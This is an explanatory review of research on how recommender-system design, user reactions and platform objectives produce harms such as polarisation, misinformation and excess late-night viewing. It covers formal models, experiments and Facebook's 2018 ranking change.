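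The effect on showings may also be temporary if the set of posts is fixed and one is clearly best, because every good algorithm then ends up showing little else, whatever the feedback rates. On a real platform, the effect would probably last because new posts keep arriving and the algorithm never finishes learning.

### Is this platform fully aligned?

Dai and colleagues describe the platform's objective as "fully aligned with user welfare", but that depends on leaving out some of the harm. As they acknowledge, their utilities measure how much a user likes each post, while the harms they discuss, such as a hostile atmosphere or a polarised society, affect people in other ways.

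Suppose each showing of either parking post gives the viewer 1 unit of utility, but each reaction to the rant is unpleasant for other users and lowers their combined utility by 0.1. Showing the guide 500 times produces 500 units. Showing the rant 500 times also gives its viewers 500 units, but it draws 400 reactions, which take 40 units from other users and leave a total of 460. A platform that maximised the sum of its users' utilities would therefore favour the guide. The platform in the paper ranks the two posts equally because its objective covers each user's taste in posts but omits this externality, which is part of user welfare.

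The result is still useful to engineers. Two teams could build recommenders that have the same objective and equally low regret but treat provocative posts in opposite ways. Anyone who reviewed only the objective would miss the difference.

It is less certain that reactions encourage authors to write more rants, because many reactions to a rant are hostile. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) models authors who dislike negative reactions, citing evidence that such feedback tends to reduce their activity. If 250 of the rant's 400 reactions are hostile, and each hostile reaction cancels a friendly one, the rant's author gets a net score of −100, while the guide's author gets +100. The paper also considers the possibility that some authors enjoy the hostility.

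### Do provocative posts really draw more reactions?

Evidence from Germany suggests that negative political videos often have a higher feedback rate, meaning more reactions per showing. According to *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), political videos with a negative tone got 12.3% more comments than neutral ones. They also got 8.3% more views, so the increase in comments per view was less than 4%. The difference was larger for videos linked to disgust, which got almost twice as many shares and about 50% more views, or roughly 32% more shares per view.

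News posts showed the opposite pattern in a study of six countries. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) reports that negative posts got 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other news posts, with no significant difference in shares. These are totals per post, so they could be lower because fewer people saw the negative posts or because fewer of those who saw them responded.

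The answer also depends on which reaction the platform counts. Earlier research reviewed in *Signals in the Noise* (2025) found that positive posts generally get more likes, while controversial ones often get more comments. Reactions also differ between audiences. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) found that in Democratic-leaning areas of the United States, about 0.8% of the people reached by posts about racial justice commented on them, compared with 1.3% in Republican-leaning areas. Quick reactions such as likes were more common in the Democratic-leaning areas. The model therefore simplifies considerably by giving each post a single fixed feedback rate.

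Platforms can influence these rates through design. Dai and colleagues cite studies in which an item's position on the page affected how often people clicked on it, and adverts with images drew more engagement than text-only adverts. Hiding who liked a post may have less effect. After X made likes private, *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) found no group-level increase in people's stated willingness to like posts that might embarrass them, although individual participants reported being more willing when likes were private.

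### Friends from one's own group

Dai and colleagues consider an earlier study of Facebook the closest real-world evidence for the model. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) asked 662 American users about the first 60 posts in their News Feed, Facebook's main feed. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post by a person, and research staff recorded each author's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those by people of the user's own racial group 1.19 places higher on average.

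In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, posts from the user's own religious group ranked 1.11 places higher. Users in neither country stated much preference for their own group's posts. Nobody had told them that the study concerned race or religion, and none of the 50 Americans asked to guess its purpose mentioned race, which makes it less likely that users were hiding a preference.

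A smaller sample of 104 Americans also showed the researchers the ten posts they had most recently reacted to. Posts from their own group made up 44.7% of the ten they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in their feed and 59.9% of the ten they had reacted to. If the first ten posts are typical of what these people see, they were about one and a half times as likely to react to a post from their own group as to one from outside it. So people can react at different rates to posts they say they want equally.

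Agan and colleagues argue that algorithms can learn prejudice from hurried choices, because prejudice affects quick decisions more than careful ones. In a laboratory experiment, 981 people chose films recommended by strangers whose names suggested their race and gender. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 3.1 points for people rushed by a fast countdown. The researchers then trained algorithms on these choices. The one trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher, compared with about one place for the one trained on unhurried choices.

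In a second experiment, 753 white men showed no significant preference for their own group, whether or not they were hurried. Algorithms trained on their choices still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places for hurried choices and 1.9 for unhurried ones. Averaging over many similar choices removes much of the noise, so an algorithm can turn a slight tendency into a consistent ranking.

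Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, People You May Know, showed no detectable bias in either country. This fits the explanation, since users report thinking harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to react to. However, the two tools differ in other ways.

None of this tests Dai and colleagues' theorems. Facebook ranks posts largely by predicted engagement, so it would favour posts that attract reactions even if its learning algorithm were perfectly balanced. Agan and colleagues also describe a different mechanism, in which the algorithm misinterprets the clicks it observes. In Dai and colleagues' model, the algorithm correctly interprets the reactions it observes, but many reactions go unobserved.

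### Correcting for reactions

Dai and colleagues recommend that platforms check not only an algorithm's regret but also how often it shows posts and how many visible reactions they get as the feedback rate changes. The best pattern depends on the content. A platform might want more visible reactions to posts that start constructive discussions and fewer to incendiary ones. The paper's algorithms apply one rule to all posts, so treating posts differently would need further work.

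Balance also wastes reactions, which are already scarce. The rule that shows every post 20 times learns from just one randomly chosen reaction in each block and discards the rest. With equal showings, the rant still gets four times as many reactions as the guide. A platform worried about authors' incentives might do better to change what it rewards, for example by paying authors according to surveys of their readers.

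Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they want to see. The platform can then learn which kinds of post have engagement that overstates users' preferences, and lower its predictions for those posts, without deciding in advance which groups might be affected. Another option, which needs no survey, is to compare a hastier behaviour, such as pausing on a post, with a less hasty one, such as commenting on it. The difference between them helps to estimate the bias.

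This second option could backfire. Commenting takes more thought than pausing on a post, but controversial posts often attract more comments. A platform that relied more on comments might reduce the bias towards people's own groups but promote more arguments.

### A penalty that changes nothing

In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) assume that the platform filters every harmful item out of its recommendations. Users can still find such items elsewhere. For example, a social network might refuse to recommend fake-news sites, but its users can visit them anyway.

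At each step the user either clicks on a recommendation or ignores the list and picks something from all the content available, some of it harmful. Every item has a score for how much the user likes it, and the chance of picking an item in this second way is proportional to its score. The harmful share is the total score of all harmful items divided by the total score of everything. This gives:

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × harmful share

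The platform tries to maximise clicks minus a penalty for harm:

Objective = P(click) − λ × P(harm)

The number λ (lambda) sets how many clicks the platform would give up to prevent one harmful choice.

If tastes never change, the harmful share is a constant, h, and the objective can be rearranged as P(click) × (1 + λh) − λh. The platform can affect only P(click), and more clicks always raise the total, because a user who clicks on a safe recommendation isn't choosing something harmful. The most clickable list is therefore the best one whether λ is 0 or 1,000, so adding a harm penalty to such a system wouldn't change its recommendations.

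### When tastes follow choices

The penalty begins to matter once choices affect tastes. Chee and colleagues use "attraction dynamics", in which each choice pulls a person's taste towards the chosen item while their original taste pulls it back:

New taste = β × original taste + α × chosen item + (1 − α − β) × current taste

Here β is the pull of the original taste and α is the pull of the item. For example, a scale for car videos might have repair lessons at −1 and professional racing at +1. Street racing videos, which the platform never recommends, are also at +1. A viewer who starts at 0 likes all three equally, so the harmful share is one-third.

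With α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, the taste of a viewer who keeps choosing professional racing moves to 0.5, then 0.675, then 0.736, and eventually settles at about 0.77. The model scores each item as e^(taste × position), so the harmful share rises to 45%. It would have fallen to 15% if the viewer had kept choosing repair lessons instead, even though both kinds of recommendation are harmless in themselves.

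Now compare two lists, one of which gets more clicks:

| List | P(click) | Harmful share | P(harm) | Objective if λ = 1 | Objective if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| More clickable, tastes fixed | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.685 | 0.55 |
| More clickable, tastes shift | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.655 | 0.25 |

When tastes shift, the more clickable list more than doubles the chance of a harmful choice, from 0.020 to 0.045. Users ignore the recommendations less often, but when they do, they are three times as likely to pick something harmful. The original list is better if λ is above 4. A platform that assumed fixed tastes would predict the results in the second row, but the actual results would be those in the third.

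Chee and colleagues prove that one possible fix can go wrong by any amount. In this approach, the platform picks the best list for the user's current taste, works out where that list would eventually lead the user's taste, and repeats both steps for the new taste. Each time it picks a list, it treats the user's taste as fixed, so it again picks the most clickable list and ignores λ.

In one counterexample, a user slightly prefers a safe item that resembles a harmful one to a safe item that doesn't. The platform recommends the lookalike, the user's taste shifts towards it, and by the next round it is clearly the item the user is most likely to click. When the user ignores the recommendations, they then pick the harmful item about half the time. Recommending the other safe item would have brought almost as many clicks and caused almost no harm.

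Chee and colleagues' method estimates how a small change in the recommendations would affect both what users choose now and where their tastes will settle. It makes the changes that improve the objective, then repeats. It isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, so they run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

### An experiment with film ratings

To test the method, Chee and colleagues combined film ratings from MovieLens with parental guidance from IMDb. They called a film harmful if it was rated "Severe" in any of five categories, such as violence or profanity. For each of five genres, they took the 100 most-rated films and 100 users, and estimated the users' tastes from their ratings. They then simulated how those tastes would change if the platform recommended one harmless film at a time. They set λ at 100, so one harmful choice cancelled out 100 clicks.

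The results for science fiction were the most favourable:

| Policy | P(click) | P(harm) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chee and colleagues' method | 0.812 | 0.037 | −2.9 |
| Most clickable film for the user's original taste | 0.749 | 0.054 | −4.6 |
| Alternating method | 0.742 | 0.055 | −4.8 |
| Random harmless film | 0.385 | 0.129 | −12.5 |

The paper reports that its new method improves the objective by up to 77% over random recommendations, but few platforms recommend films at random. The gain is about 37% over recommending the most clickable film, which is closer to normal practice. In the fantasy genre, the new method barely beat the alternating one, scoring −2.754 against −2.760.

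More surprisingly, the method usually increased clicks as well as reducing harm. It chose films that users would come to like and that were unlike the harmful ones. If this held on a real platform, its owners would have a commercial reason to adopt the method. The advantage shrank when users' original tastes had a stronger pull, or when harmful films had a stronger pull relative to harmless ones.

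### How far the film result reaches

The method deliberately changes people's tastes, and its success is measured by the tastes they end up with. Carroll and colleagues designed their penalty to discourage this kind of influence. Someone who loves violent films would get recommendations that gradually made them love something else, without anyone asking whether they agreed. That may be acceptable for videos of dangerous stunts, but it is hard to justify for every film with severe profanity.

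The objective is also only partly well-meaning, because it rewards clicks and penalises harm but doesn't measure whether users value what they click on. But the argument would apply to better objectives too. A platform that maximised satisfaction could make the same mistake if it judged every list by users' current tastes and ignored how the list would change those tastes.

The experiment is semi-synthetic. It uses real ratings, but the researchers chose the rule by which tastes change, and no real user saw a recommendation. Tastes may be more stable than the rule implies. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* draws on hedonic adaptation, a psychological theory that people tend to return to their earlier opinions after a temporary change. Chee and colleagues' formula allows for some of this by including a pull towards the original taste, but nobody has measured how strong that pull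 is.

The definition of harm is also crude, because an adult who enjoys a gory film has not necessarily been harmed. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) offers a better starting point by combining records of users' preferences with content warnings, for example about the death of an animal. Users can decide which warnings matter to them, and researchers can test whether personalised recommendations show users more of the content they want to avoid.

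Real filters are also far from perfect. Oak and colleagues cite reviews that found detectable risks to users in 8–10% of recommendations. Platforms with such filters can probably prevent more harm by improving them than by predicting where harmless recommendations might lead.

Chee and colleagues, three of whom worked at Meta, also assume that a person who ignores the recommendations will choose other content, which might be harmful, rather than stop browsing. Their model therefore treats every click on a recommendation as some protection against harmful content, and treats time spent on the platform as harmless.

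## How can users' reactions to one another defeat a well-meaning platform?

A platform could give every user better posts and still leave them all worse off, because users also react to one another. They quarrel, imitate each other and compete for attention, and a change that helps each person separately can make these reactions more harmful.

Chang and Vong (2022), in *Perverse Ethical Concerns*, study a platform that filters out misinformation. The platform gives some weight to its users' welfare as well as its profit, so it filters harder than a purely selfish platform would. Its users become better informed, but Chang and Vong prove that these users may also disagree more, and that the harm from disagreement can outweigh the benefit of knowing more.

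### Better informed but further apart

Suppose a town is arguing about how much a planned incinerator would pollute. Everyone starts with the same rough estimate, set at zero, and then reads about the subject on the platform. Each person's feed contains different reports, so each person gets a different signal, equal to the truth plus an error. Filtering out false reports makes the errors smaller.

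Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher precision means less uncertainty. Let p be the precision of the estimate that people start with, and h the precision of their signals. A rational user combines the two like this:

New estimate = signal × h/(p + h)

The expected squared disagreement between two such users is 2h/(p + h)². With p = 1, it works out as follows:

| Signal precision (h) | Squared gap between two signals | Weight on own signal | Squared disagreement | Squared error of each estimate |
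|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.2 |

Disagreement peaks at intermediate signal quality, when h = p, because people put a lot of trust in signals that still differ considerably. Users mostly ignore poor signals and stay close to their shared estimate, while excellent signals bring everyone near the truth.

Chang and Vong describe a learning effect, which brings users' signals closer together, and an opposing confidence effect, which makes users rely more on their own signals and so magnifies the differences that remain. As h rises from 0.25 to 1, the squared gap between signals falls to a quarter of its size, but the larger weight multiplies its effect by 6.25.

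Disagreement harms everyone in the model because it stands for conflicts such as online abuse and violence. Suppose each user's loss is the squared error plus 2.5 times the squared disagreement. As filtering improves from h = 0.25 to h = 1, the loss rises from 1.6 to 1.75, but at h = 4 it is down to 1.0. If disagreement counted for less than about 1.7 times as much as error, even the improvement from h = 0.25 to h = 1 would reduce the loss.

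### Why doesn't the platform see it coming?

The platform understands all this, but its users can't see how hard it filters, so they have to guess. Suppose a selfish platform would filter to h = 0.25, and users who expect this give their signals a weight of 0.2. A platform that cares about its users considers filtering to h = 1, which would reduce disagreement from 0.32 to 0.08 if the weight stayed at 0.2. But users who know that the platform cares expect harder filtering and raise the weight to 0.5, so disagreement rises to 0.50 instead.

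The platform can't repair the damage by filtering less. As long as users give their signals a weight of 0.5, going back to h = 0.25 would raise disagreement to 2. If the platform announced that it was filtering less, nobody could verify the claim.

Publishing the filter removes the problem. Users' trust then depends on the actual filter, so the platform accounts for the confidence effect when choosing it. Chang and Vong prove that if filters are public, a platform that cares about its users never leaves them worse off than a selfish one does.

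That guarantee applies when comparing two platforms that both publish their filters, and it doesn't ensure more filtering. If all users are rational, a selfish platform in this model would stop filtering once its filter was public. These users correctly discount poor signals, so on average they enjoy the feed just as much at any level of filtering, and the platform would gain nothing by paying to filter.

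### When caring backfires

The harm arises only if most users are rational. Chang and Vong also model credulous users, who take their signals at face value. Two credulous users disagree by as much as their signals differ, so their squared disagreement falls from 8 to 2 to 0.5 as filtering improves. Disagreement between a credulous user and a rational one falls too. Credulous users still disagree more than rational ones at every level of filtering.

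The platform's concern for its users also has to be fairly weak. In the example, a platform that starts at h = 0.25 must raise h above 4, sixteen times the original precision, before rational users disagree less than they did at the start. The shared estimate must also be more precise than the signals, so on a new subject that people know little about, any extra filtering reduces disagreement.

A law that requires a minimum level of filtering, or police action against people who spread false stories, can also increase conflict among rational users unless it improves signals enough to pass the same threshold. Media literacy campaigns reduce conflict directly by teaching credulous users to discount what they read, but they also give the platform less reason to filter. Chang and Vong therefore recommend combining these campaigns with a legal minimum, which stops the platform from cutting back.

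*Perverse ethical concerns* (2025), the published version of the paper, recasts the model as a coordination game, in which people do better when their actions match. It again concludes that a platform's concern can backfire and that regulation works only if it is aggressive enough.

Chang and Vong cite experiments in which people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy, but nobody has tested the whole mechanism on a platform. The least realistic assumption is probably that users correctly infer how strictly the platform filters. Many people have mistaken beliefs about what a recommender is for, so they may well misjudge its filter too. If they didn't notice the improvement, the weight would stay at 0.2 and disagreement would fall, as the platform intended. If they overestimated it, the result could be worse than the model predicts.

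### Posting what gets likes

The users in Chang and Vong's model read posts but don't write them. In *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (Kanik and Hakobyan, 2024), users want likes and choose which opinion to post, though their own opinions are fixed.

Take 100 people, of whom 45 are on the left, 45 on the right and 10 neutral. Each has 20 followers and sees posts from 20 people, in both cases nine from the left, nine from the right and two neutral. People like a post only if it matches their own opinion. With invented values that fit the model, the pay-offs are:

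- An author gains 2 for each like.
- Anyone who sees a post that matches their opinion gains 1 for each like it has, because its popularity is reassuring.
- Anyone who sees a post they disagree with loses 1 for each like it has, or 2 if it comes from the opposite side.

Authors also see their own posts. A neutral person who posts honestly gets two likes and gains 3 from each, for a total of 6. If the same person posts a left-wing or right-wing opinion, nine people like it. Each like is now worth only 1, because the author dislikes seeing the post succeed, but the total is 9. So all ten neutral people take a side, and we can assume that half go each way. The table compares the results for one user of each kind:

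| Source of gain or loss | Neutral user, if everyone is honest | Neutral user, if neutrals take sides | Partisan user, if everyone is honest | Partisan user, if neutrals take sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own post | 6 | 9 | 27 | 27 |
| Others' posts that match their opinion | 4 | 0 | 81 | 90 |
| Others' posts that don't | −162 | −180 | −166 | −180 |
| Total | −152 | −171 | −58 | −63 |

Each neutral user gained 3 by switching, but together they removed every neutral post from the platform and increased the number of partisan posts. Kanik and Hakobyan call this a popularity trap. In this example it also hurts partisans, because each of them sees one more ally and one more opponent in place of two neutrals, and the opponent does twice as much harm as the ally does good.

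The negative totals mean that everyone would have been better off if nobody had discussed the subject online. This happens with intense subjects in a divided society. If the subject were lighter, such as food, and disagreement did a tenth as much harm, the same behaviour would benefit everyone. Neutral users would go from −6.2 to −0.9, and partisans from 91.4 to 99.

When most people are neutral, as during a national celebration, the incentive is reversed and partisans post neutral messages. This always benefits neutral users but can trap the partisans.

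Transparency doesn't help, because users in the model already know how their followers are divided. They have no way to commit jointly to honesty. Anyone who kept such a promise while others broke it would lose likes and still see the partisan posts. A platform could instead make likes matter less to authors. In the example, neutral users would post honestly if each like they received were worth less than about 1.57 instead of 2. But doing this for every subject would also remove the benefits on light subjects.

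### Is it better to show people what they agree with?

A well-meaning platform might try to show each post to a cross-section of the public, but in this model, doing so creates the temptation to take sides. Kanik and Hakobyan compare this platform with one that maximises likes by showing each post only to people who agree with it, up to a fixed maximum audience.

Suppose a post can reach at most 20 people. An honest neutral post now reaches all ten neutral users and gives its author a score of 10 × 3 = 30. A partisan post reaches 20 partisans but gives a neutral author only 20 × 1 = 20, so the neutral author does better by posting honestly. If each post went to a cross-section of 20 users instead, the honest post would get two likes and the partisan post would get nine, as before.

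This works only if no post can reach very many people. If a post could reach up to 40 people, the honest post would still earn 30, because there are only ten neutral users to show it to, while the partisan post would earn 40. The two posts earn the same when the maximum is 30. On a platform where posts can go viral, matching posts to sympathetic readers may therefore do little to make authors honest. It would still limit the damage, since users wouldn't see posts from others that they disagree with.

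The model's fixed opinions matter a great deal here because they rule out the usual objections to such feeds, that they keep people from learning or make them more extreme. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024), in *Feed for good?*, let users learn from one another and reach a much less favourable conclusion. The platform in their model maximises engagement by relying too heavily on similarities between users, which locks them in echo chambers. As it grows very large, learning vanishes, presumably because the platform can fill each feed with people so similar to the reader that they have little to teach.

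The chronological feeds that platforms reintroduced after the EU's Digital Services Act are insufficient in this model. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix therefore design a replacement, which they call the "breaking echo chambers" algorithm.

### When an echo chamber polarises less

Breaking up echo chambers doesn't necessarily make people act more alike. Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, consider a platform that wants to steer collective action towards a target, such as a certain level of participation in an election campaign. The platform can only choose who sees which posts, and can't write or edit them.

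The users lean left or right, and their posts usually reflect their leaning. Each user wants to act in line with their own leaning, the public mood (the sum of everyone's posts) and what other users do. A post is therefore evidence about the mood and about how its author will act.

Chitiva and Hernández prove that the total of everyone's actions depends on how many people see each post, not on who they are. In one example with four users, the platform gives a left-leaning user's post one extra reader. The total is 20.70 whoever that reader is. But polarisation, measured as the variance of users' actions, rises by 13.7% if the reader also leans left, and falls by 3.7% or 6.7% if the reader is one of the two right-leaning users. A regulator could therefore require the less polarising choice at no loss to the platform.

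In that case, mixing the two sides reduced polarisation. A second example has six users, three from each side, and compares an echo chamber with a feed that shows people only posts from the other side:

| Others' posts in the feed | Squared gap, users on the same side | Squared gap, users on opposite sides | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own side only | 0.000001 | 1.7148 | 0.4287 |
| Other side only | 0.4982 | 1.7112 | 0.5108 |

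In the echo chamber, all three allies see the same three posts and act almost identically. In the other feed, each user sees their own posts and their opponents' posts, but not their allies'. Allies therefore respond to different information and their actions diverge, while the distance between the two sides hardly changes.

This happens when users read posts mainly to learn the public mood, which in this example matters much more to them than their own leaning. When their leaning matters more, the echo chamber is the more polarising of the two. The result also depends on counting disagreement among allies as polarisation. Most people who worry about polarisation mean the distance between opposing sides, and by that measure the echo chamber is still very slightly worse.

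### Good results from misled users

Chitiva and Hernández give two examples in which showing everyone every post is not best for users. In one, again with three users on each side, every user is better off with a feed that shows only the other side's posts than with full sharing. Users treat these posts as a fair sample of opinion, so the two sides move towards each other, which makes it easier to act alike. Their actions fit the true public mood less well, but in this example they care little about that.

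In the other counterexample, five users lean right and one leans left. If the platform hides the left-leaning user's posts from the others, the five gain 0.17 each, or 0.85 together, and the sixth loses 0.71. Total welfare rises, so a platform that maximised the sum of its users' utilities would hide those posts.

Both gains depend on the assumption that users know how many people see each post but infer nothing from which posts the platform shows them. Chitiva and Hernández think this is realistic for a large platform whose algorithm outsiders can't observe. If users knew how the platform chose posts, the model's predictions would no longer apply.

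The hidden filter in Chang and Vong's model prevents a platform that cares about its users from judging the consequences of its own choices, while in the other model a hidden selection rule can make users better off by misleading them. That benefit isn't a good reason to keep the rule hidden. A platform that hid the rule for this benefit would have to decide for its users that agreeing with each other is worth being wrong about public opinion, and it could use the same secrecy to steer an election.

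### When popularity ranks the news

In all these models, users' reactions to one another cause harm that no single user intends. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, describe a case in which the platform's goal is also at fault. It wants as many clicks, likes and shares as possible, and it ranks news by popularity:

Popularity = clicks + η × (likes and shares)

One like or share counts as η (eta) clicks, where η is the weight. Users tend to click on items near the top, and mostly on items from their own side. They like or share only items close to their own opinion, and users with more extreme opinions do so more often.

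If a share counts as much as 20 clicks (η = 20), an extreme report with 60 clicks and 6 shares outranks a moderate one with 100 clicks and 2 shares, by 180 to 140. Its higher position brings it more clicks, including from people who would never share it, and some of the new readers share it too.

Uneven reactions also gave provocative posts an advantage in the model by Dai and colleagues, but that platform was trying to learn what users valued, whereas Germano and colleagues' platform rewards the reactions themselves. In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people read (misinformation) from 2.4 to 3.6, and the distance between what the two sides read (polarisation) from 1.8 to 2.8. Reports near the truth lose readers to those further away, which Germano and colleagues call "crowding-out the truth". Personalised rankings increase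 polarisation further but have little effect on misinformation.

The result depends on extreme users being more active, and there is good evidence that they are. Germano and colleagues cite a study of more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which sharing of political news was concentrated at the two ends of the political range. Sharing of sport and entertainment showed no such pattern, so the concentration probably doesn't reflect the overall make-up of Facebook's users.

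Publishing η would change nothing by itself, since users in this model click and share according to fixed habits. But a platform that cared about its users could simply lower η. The reduction wouldn't have to be drastic to be useful, unlike the filter in Chang and Vong's model. For platforms that don't care, Germano and colleagues propose an "engagement tax" on each like or share, which would make a high η less profitable. The tax would work like one on pollution, and the government wouldn't have to judge which posts were true. It could also be higher for politics than for entertainment.

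Facebook's 2018 turn towards "meaningful social interactions", which gave more weight to reactions and shares, provided a partial test. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, Germano and colleagues compared people who relied on the internet for political information, and on Facebook in particular, with people who didn't. After the change, the first group became more likely to report extreme political positions, and their hostility towards the other side grew relative to the second group's.

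Nobody assigned people to these groups at random, so something else that affected internet users at the time could explain part of the difference. The later experiments on Facebook, which randomly assigned users, changed what people saw but not their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that those experiments lasted only three months and altered the feeds of a small fraction of users, whereas the 2018 change affected everyone at once. Their reply is reasonable, especially if the harm comes from how users influence one another.

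## How much of the harm on real platforms comes from what users do?

People watch an outrage clip in a feed because the recommender showed it and because they didn't scroll past. Suppose a neutral feed contains 10 such clips in every 100 videos and an engagement-ranked feed contains 30. Suppose also that a casual viewer watches 20% of the outrage clips they are shown, and a keen viewer watches 50%.

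| Clips watched per 100 videos | Casual viewer | Keen viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral feed | 2 | 5 |
| Engagement-ranked feed | 6 | 15 |

Of the 13 extra clips in the rise from 2 to 15, the change of feed alone would add 4 and the viewer's keenness alone would add 3. The other 6 appear only when a keen viewer uses an engagement-ranked feed, so nobody can assign them to either cause alone. Researchers can still study the effect of changing the feed while the viewer stays the same, or the reverse. Even this is difficult on a real platform, because the recommender learns from what viewers do.

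### Celebrities tell people to go to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the results of a campaign to reduce late-night viewing. One of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, ran the campaign in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

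The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. From 29 April to 6 May, when these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder videos. Each user's bonus ended once one reminder had appeared in their feed. Everyone else kept the ordinary ranking, in which the reminders usually scored too low to appear. Luo and colleagues then compared 100,000 users from each group.

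During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group late at night and 2.18% more overall. A reminder reached 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group. If the entire effect came from the additional 16.2% of people who received a reminder, it raised their late-night use by 93%. That is a very large effect for one boosted video in a feed that typically contains about 400 a day.

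After the campaign, total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference became too small to detect, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Users who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no change. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change for anyone.

### What the recommender may have learned

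Luo and colleagues think that the reminders revealed a taste the recommender had underestimated. A recommender that believes someone has little interest in celebrities rarely shows them any, so it gets little evidence that it is wrong. In the paper's model, the platform revises its estimate like this:

New estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true preference

The weight ω (omega) is higher when users' recent behaviour is more informative. Suppose the platform estimates that celebrity videos should make up 0.2 of a user's feed, while the right share is 0.6. After an ordinary week, with ω at 0.1, the estimate rises only to 0.24. If the platform ignores changes smaller than 0.1, because revising its policy takes resources, the feed doesn't change. A campaign that puts a celebrity in front of the user might raise ω to 0.5. The estimate then rises to 0.40, and the platform changes the feed.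 Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration".

If they are right, the mix of recommended videos should have changed too, and it did:

| Category | Share of the control group's feed | Relative change in campaign week | Relative change in next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
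| Current affairs and news | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain the most.

The main rival explanation is that the reminders worked as advertisements, making people keener on celebrities and similar entertainment. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated how often the platform recommended each category from how often people played the recommended videos. People became more likely to play recommended videos in almost every category, but the increase was not significantly related to how closely the category was linked to celebrities, which counts against simple advertising. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had also become better at choosing videos within each category.

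In a further test, the share of celebrity videos rose most for users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

There is also reason for doubt in the table. If the recommender had mainly learned that people liked celebrities, celebrity videos should have had the largest lasting gain, but games gained more than six times as much in relative terms. Perhaps the reminders kept some people up, late nights became a habit, and people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m. In that case, part of the shift would come from the hour rather than from what the recommender had learned about celebrities. The platform could test directly whether retraining caused the lasting increase by running the campaign for two groups and excluding one group's reactions from the recommender's training data. If the increase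 persisted only in the group whose reactions were included, retraining would be the cause.

### Harm or better matching?

Luo and colleagues describe the new feeds as better matched to users' tastes. This is true almost by definition in their model, which attributes more watching to a better match. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows another possibility, that the new feeds were harder to stop watching. Either explanation would account for longer sessions and a higher share of videos played.

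The late hour makes harm more likely. The platform ran the campaign because it accepted that excessive late-night use can deprive people of sleep, and the campaign failed by that standard. But a nurse coming off a night shift may have welcomed better videos at 4 a.m. Nobody asked users how they slept or whether they had meant to stay so long, and Luo and colleagues leave the effect on welfare open. They also suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover unmet demand, but acknowledge that this is in tension with the aim of getting people to bed.

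The result is also awkward for a well-meaning platform, since a routine A/B test would have counted the campaign as a success because use went up and stayed up. Users did the extra viewing, but after a ranking change that none of them had requested. Random assignment establishes that the boost caused the increase, but not how much of the viewing in later weeks came from people's new habits and how much from the recommender's new estimates.

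### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change had a much larger reach and altered what people published as well as what they watched. Mosseri (2018), who ran News Feed at the time, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would favour posts that spark conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told product teams to focus on helping people have more meaningful social interactions instead of on relevant content. Fortune (2018) reported that the shift was likely to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

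Internal documents suggest that Facebook also wanted to quickly reverse a decline in commenting, liking and resharing in late 2017, according to Metz's report for CNN Business. Engineers built a new measure that gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of the relationship between the people involved. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook counted an emoji reaction, such as the angry face, as five likes.

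On Facebook, comments and reshares helped a post spread whether people were congratulating a cousin or arguing with a stranger. The company's data scientists later warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, according to memos obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021). They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and concluded that the heavy weight the ranking system gave to reshares had amplified angry voices.

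Facebook's researchers found that political parties and publishers were turning towards outrage, which brought comments and reactions that spread their posts further, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Jonah Peretti, who ran the news and entertainment site BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that its system rewarded divisiveness, and said his staff felt pressure to make bad content, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. Some European political parties told Facebook they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform, The Wall Street Journal reports.

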